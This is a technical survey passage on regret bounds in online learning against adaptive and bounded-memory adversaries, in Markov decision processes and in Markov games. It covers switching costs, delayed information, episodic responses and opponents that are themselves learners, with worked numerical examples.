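These lower bounds rely on costs that are linked over time. If the costs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that about log log T switches are enough for regret of order √T, up to a tiny factor.

Even under full information, environments with a more general memory are harder than those that only penalize switching. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves a lower bound of T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T) for a memory of one action, where the 2013 work had needed two. In its environment, the learner's loss in each round is the loss of its previous action, plus a penalty if it has just switched. After the round, the learner sees the loss that every current action would have given, but these all depend on the same previous action,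 so it learns the loss of that action only, as under bandit feedback. The constant is small, so the bound is about 1 for a million rounds and exceeds √T only after some 10^28 rounds.

| What the cost depends on, besides the current action | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √T | √T |
| Whether the learner has just switched | √T | T^(2/3) |
| The last m actions, for a fixed m of at least 1 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
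| All past actions | T | T |

The table gives the best possible policy regret against constant actions, ignoring logarithms.

Dekel and colleagues also point out that a problem with a switching fee is a Markov decision process whose state is the learner's previous action. They conclude that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in online Markov decision processes with bandit feedback, even though the environment in their example is open-loop. However, this system does not mix, because the starting state matters forever under the stationary policy of repeating the previous action. Their lower bound therefore does not apply to the mixing systems for which Neu and György proved their T^(2/3) bound.

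### Where bounded memory is not enough

A constant action can be a poor comparator. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) give an example with two actions, where an action has loss 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and loss 0 otherwise. A learner that always plays the same action has a total loss of T − 1 over T rounds but no policy regret, because the other constant action is just as bad. Alternating between the two would have given a total loss of 0.

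Bounded memory is no longer enough once the learner is compared with every possible sequence of actions. Even an environment with no memory can set its costs by coin flips, which the learner cannot predict, while the best sequence avoids every cost. Malik and colleagues therefore also require that the rule turning recent actions into a cost never changes. This is still not enough, because the rule can work like a combination lock. Every action costs 1 unless the learner's last m − 1 actions match a secret code, and then one action is free. With two actions and m = 20, there are about half a million codes to try.

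Low regret is possible if an action's cost depends only on how often the learner has played it in the last m rounds, as when a worker tires of a repeated task. With K actions, the learner then has only mK costs to learn, and over T rounds it can achieve regret of order mK√T against the best sequence of actions, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can guarantee regret below order √(mKT).

It also matters whose moves the environment remembers. In the definition used by Arora and colleagues, costs depend on the learner's last m actions and not on anything the environment did. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* that an opponent with a sliding window over both players' moves can leave itself reminders in its own moves, and so preserve information from the first round indefinitely. The one-round opponent in the repeated game of Liu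 and colleagues did this by repeating its own last action.

### Delayed information

In problems with states, limiting the environment's memory is not enough to make low external regret possible. In the three-state system of Yu and colleagues, an environment that remembers only one action forces external regret of at least 0.125T. What matters in these problems is how recent the environment's information is.

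In the two-state example, the system stays where it is with probability 0.9 and no action has any effect. Suppose that in round t the environment knows the states only up to round t − d. The system is then in the last state that the environment saw with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^d. The environment's best choice is to put a cost of 1 on that state and 0 on the other. The learner pays 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^d on average, the steady-state comparator pays 0.5, and the gap is

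0.5 × 0.8^d per round.

With d = 0 this is the 0.5 of the current-state environment, and with d = 1 the 0.4 of the past-only one. In the first d rounds the environment knows only the starting state, and these rounds add 2.5 × (1 − 0.8^d) in total. Over a million rounds, the external regret is:

| Delay in rounds | External regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 53,700 |
| 31 | 498 |
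| 62 | 3 |

For any fixed delay, the regret is still proportional to T. But a delay of ln T / ln 1.25, or about 4.5 ln T, reduces it to a constant, and half that delay reduces it to order √T.

The same holds for systems that the learner can influence, if they satisfy the strong mixing condition of Guan and colleagues. Suppose the learner is MDP-E, which computes its policies from the announced cost functions alone, and the environment knows only the states up to X_{t−d} and the actions taken before X_{t−d} when it chooses f_t.

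1. Take everything up to X_{t−d} as given. All cost functions up to f_t are then settled, apart from random draws by the environment that have nothing to do with later states. The learner's policies up to P_t are settled as well.
2. From round t − d to round t, the state therefore moves under fixed policies, and the announcements made in the meantime reveal nothing about these moves.
3. Each of the d moves shrinks the influence of X_{t−d} by the factor e^(−1/τ), where τ is now the mixing constant. What is left of it at round t is at most 2e^(−d/τ).

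With a delay of d rounds, step 1 of the open-loop proof holds again, up to an error that shrinks as d grows. This is because the distribution of the state, given the announced costs, is close enough to the steady state. MDP-E's external regret is then at most its open-loop bound plus 2Te^(−d/τ), and a delay of τ ln T rounds reduces the extra term to 2. For the three-state system with p = 0.1 and T = 100 million, that delay is about 175 rounds.

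This does not improve policy regret. Even if the environment that punishes the learner forever for its first action started only after 175 rounds, policy regret would still be proportional to T.

Delays in the learner's own information raise regret. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies a learner that finds out the costs of an episode only some episodes later, while an open-loop environment sets both costs and delays. With full information, its regret over K episodes is of order √(K + D), where D is the sum of all delays. If every episode's costs arrive ten episodes late, this quantity is about 3.3 times what it would be without delays.

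### Responses only between episodes

The environment also cannot react to the current state if it must choose its costs for a whole episode in advance. Suppose play consists of K episodes of H rounds, and every episode starts in the same state. Before each episode, the environment fixes all H cost functions, and it may base them on everything that happened in earlier episodes.

This restores step 1 completely. The cost functions are constants within an episode, as that step requires. Because the start is fixed, earlier episodes affect the learner's states only through its choice of policy. Each episode is then one round of a stateless problem, in which the learner picks a policy and the environment picks a cost for every policy. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees all costs, it can compute its policies from past costs alone. The run-by-run argument for exponential weights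 then applies, and external regret is of order √K whether or not the environment responds between episodes. That argument fails under bandit feedback, as it did without states.

In the two-state example with ten episodes of ten rounds, the regret is 0 if the environment must fix its costs before each episode, because the learner and a comparator with the same start have the same expected cost. If the environment could observe the current state in every round, the regret would be about 36.

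This limit does not bound policy regret either, because the environment can make all later episodes worse in response to the policy of the first. Blocki and colleagues consider the reverse restriction, an opponent that responds freely within a window of rounds and then forgets everything. Their example is a hospital that audits temporary staff's access to patient records. An employee may adapt to the audits during a contract, but the next employee has no memory of them. They bound a form of regret in which the opponent responds to the comparator within each window but not across windows, so it lies between external and policy regret.

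Again, each window can be treated as one round of a stateless game, with every fixed strategy as an option. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states, and this burden seems hard to avoid. When players see the outcomes of rounds but not each other's actions, no efficient algorithm achieves low regret even against an open-loop opponent, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

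### Two sufficient conditions

Bhatia and Sridharan give a general test for whether low regret is possible when costs depend on a state. Their environment does not see the random transitions, and their comparator faces the costs and dynamics that the environment actually chose. Their bound on the minimax regret is

Σ_t β_t + 2C_T + 2λ max Ω.

The term β_t measures stability. It bounds the difference between the actual and counterfactual costs of the policy that the learner uses in round t. The actual cost is the policy's cost in the state that the learner's earlier policies led to. The counterfactual cost is what the policy would have incurred in round t if the learner had used it from the start. This bound generalises step 2 of the open-loop proof, which replaced the actual distribution of the state with the steady state of the current policy.

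C_T measures the complexity of the set of policies. A policy's total is the sum over rounds of its counterfactual cost multiplied by that round's random sign, +1 or −1. C_T is the average of the largest total over all policies when the environment chooses cost functions to make this average as large as possible, knowing only the signs of earlier rounds. It is 0 for a single policy and at most √(2T ln N) for N policies. It bounds the regret that would remain if past policies had no effect on the current state.

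The two terms conflict because stability favours policies that hardly change, while low regret in the stateless sense requires following the costs. The term with λ comes from a rule that balances them by choosing the policy that minimises the total cost so far plus a penalty λΩ, which discourages abrupt changes.

In a second version of the bound, the learner keeps its policy for batches of τ rounds. If the environment has a memory of m rounds, the stability terms add up to order mT/τ, and the complexity term is of order √(Tτ) for simple sets of policies. Balancing the two gives T^(2/3), as in the reduction above. The first version recovers the √T rate for Markov decision processes that satisfy the strong mixing condition, and gives √(T log T) for a linear control system with random noise and changing quadratic costs.

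For each of the two terms, there are problems where the regret is at least of that size. In one family, the learner chooses a point in a ball and incurs a linear loss plus a charge for moving. The charge is L times the distance moved, up to a maximum of 1. In a million rounds, the regret must be at least 1,000 if L is below 1. This lower bound then rises with √L to about 12,600 at L = 159 and stays there, because a steeper charge is in effect a fixed fee. The bound at that point grows as T^(2/3), although the learner has full information. The switching fee in the table above allowed √T, but there the environment could respond to past choices only by charging the fee.

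The conditions are not necessary in every problem. Suppose the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it repeats its last choice. A constant comparator then incurs a loss of at least 1 in nearly every round, so a learner that changes its choice every time has practically no regret, however complex the set of policies is. The theorem is also non-constructive, meaning it shows that a learner with this regret exists but gives no algorithm for it.

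### Opponents that are learners themselves

Dinh and colleagues put no limit on the opponent's memory but assume that it chooses costs using an algorithm with low external regret. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains what the learner loses. In every round, the opponent picks a mixture of L given cost functions. It observes the learner's steady-state distributions but not the states that occur. Only the learner affects the state, and the system satisfies the strong mixing condition.

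Let v be the value of this game, the lowest average cost that the learner can guarantee per round. Two steps are enough to show that MDP-E then has low policy regret:

1. The opponent responds to policies and not to states, so step 1 of the open-loop proof holds and MDP-E has low external regret. Its total cost therefore exceeds that of the best fixed policy on the announced costs by only a small amount. The average of the announced cost functions is itself a mixture that the opponent could have played, and against any such mixture some policy costs at most v per round. So the learner pays at most Tv plus the small amount.
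2. Now let a fixed policy play from the start, with the opponent responding to it. Against every fixed policy, at least one of the opponent's cost functions costs the learner v or more per round. The opponent's low regret means that it does nearly as well as if it had always played that function. So the fixed policy pays at least Tv minus a small amount.

The policy regret is at most the sum of the two small amounts. Dinh and colleagues put this sum at order √(T ln L) + τ²√(T ln N), where N is the number of the learner's actions. For the stay-and-switch system over a million rounds, the bound for MDP-E was about 49,400. An opponent that runs exponential weights on 100 cost functions adds about 1,500 to this.

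Low regret depends mostly on the assumption that the game is zero-sum. A competent opponent holds every comparator to about v, the value of the game, so the learner has little to regret. By contrast, in the Stag Hunt, where both hunters gain from cooperating, two players running exponential weights could end up with policy regret of nearly T/2.

The same paper has a variant of MDP-E for problems with very many actions, which replaces ln N in the regret bound with k ln k. The value of k depends on how many policies the equilibrium mixes. The new bound is lower only if N is larger than k^k, which is 3,125 actions for k = 5. The paper also has an algorithm whose policies themselves converge to an equilibrium, whereas ordinary no-regret algorithms guarantee this only for the average of their policies.

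### Opponents that also move the state

In a Markov game, the opponent's actions affect the transitions as well as the payoffs. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in Markov games played in episodes of H rounds. The opponent chooses a policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policies, including the current one. The paper uses rewards instead of losses, which does not change the size of the regret.

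Bounding the opponent's memory is not enough for low regret here. An opponent that ignores the learner and plays a list of policies fixed in advance can force regret of order √(T A^H), where T is now the number of episodes and A is the number of the learner's actions. This happens in a game where the number of states and the number of policies on the list are of order H. The list is completely open-loop, but its policies change the transitions, and the learner does not know which policy is in force in a given episode. With two actions and H = 20, the factor in front of √T is about 1,000.

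Suppose next that the opponent's response is a fixed function of the learner's current policy. An important example from economics is a leader who announces a strategy and a follower who gives its best response. The learner could treat each policy as one option in a bandit problem, but even with 4 states, 2 actions and 5 rounds there are about a million deterministic policies. In general, no learner can avoid regret that grows with the number of policies, because the opponent's response to one policy may give no information about its response to another.

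The remaining condition, consistency, removes that difficulty. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if it responds similarly to similar policies, which lets the learner generalise from one policy to the next. If the opponent responds only to the current policy, by a fixed and consistent rule, their algorithm has policy regret of order H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT), up to logarithms, where S is the number of states and B the number of the opponent's actions. In the small example, with B = 2, the bound is 8,000 + 316√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this drops below the largest possible loss after about 7,000 episodes. A second algorithm handles opponents with longer memories, but its bound gets worse if some reachable states are very unlikely.

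*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends this to games in which neither player sees the state, only signals about it. It makes three main assumptions:

- The opponent's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, and it varies smoothly with them.
- A few consecutive signals are enough to tell different versions of the game apart.
- The learner has a set of candidate models that includes the true one, and none of them rules out any sequence of signals.

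The algorithm works in epochs of up to 2, 4, 8, … episodes and keeps one policy throughout each. The learner chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that still fits the data. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, after which the opponent responds as if the learner had always played that policy. The first m rounds of a batch serve the same purpose. If new data contradict the model used to choose the policy, a statistical test ends the epoch early. Without the test, one badly chosen policy could stay in use for a number of episodes proportional to T.

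The policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the game. No algorithm can improve on √(d_E T), where d_E measures how many different policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the rest. The proof embeds an ordinary bandit problem in a two-round game in which the opponent has only one action. In practice, d_E can be large. With 5 rounds, 4 states, windows of 2 signals, and 2 actions and 3 signals for each player, the formula for small finite games gives a d_E of at least 26,000, so the bound is useful only over many more episodes than that.

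Batching achieved only T^(2/3) regret against environments with bounded memory, and the lower bounds above show that it could not do much better. These bounds do not apply to the Markov-game results because the opponent's rule never changes. The lower bounds rely on costs that follow random walks, which obscure a small difference between actions, and a fixed rule cannot produce such costs. The learner can therefore collect data under one policy for a long time without the data going out of date.

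### A weaker goal

Mannor and Shimkin placed no limits on the environment and instead lowered the benchmark. Their original benchmark was the payoff of the learner's best response to the opponent's observed frequencies, which no learner can guarantee in general. In a repeated game without states, this payoff is a convex function of the frequencies, because it is the largest of several linear functions. With states, it need not be convex, so the best response to a mixture of two patterns may earn more than the average of the best responses to each. In that case, an opponent that follows one pattern for the first half of the game and the other for the second half can keep the learner from earning more than that average, which is below the benchmark.

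The weaker benchmark is the largest convex function that never exceeds the original one. The learner can provably reach it if it can always bring the system back to some fixed state, whatever the opponent does. This benchmark is never below the value of the game. In games where every state stays reachable, it is strictly above the value whenever the opponent's action frequencies differ from those of a worst-case strategy. So the learner benefits from an opponent's mistakes, though not always as much as the original benchmark would require.

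A still weaker goal is to match the value of the game. The learner then only has to learn the rules, because the value does not depend on how the opponent behaves. Dinh and colleagues report a regret bound of order D³S⁵N + DS√(NT) for an earlier algorithm with this goal, where S is the number of states, N the number of actions, T the number of rounds, and D a measure of how long it can take to get from one state to another. With ten states, four actions and D = 10, the first term alone is 400 million. The goal also means little if the environment can choose any costs between 0 and 1, because it could set every cost to 1. The value would then be 1 per round, and every learner would match it.

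If the opponent alone moves the state, the learner can reach the original benchmark by running a separate algorithm in each state. An action then affects only its own round, so the relative values of step 3 reduce to the costs themselves. With exponential weights, the regret in a state x visited in T_x rounds is of order √(T_x ln N). Summed over S states, the regret is at most of order √(ST ln N). For 100 states, 4 actions and a million rounds, that is about 8,300 with the usual constant.

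This guarantee does not require mixing, known transitions or an open-loop environment. The environment may even see the current state when it sets the costs, because the learner then draws its action with fresh randomness. But the comparator is evaluated in the states that the learner visited. If the environment changes the state in response to the learner's past actions, a different policy would have reached different states, and the bound does not cover its performance there.
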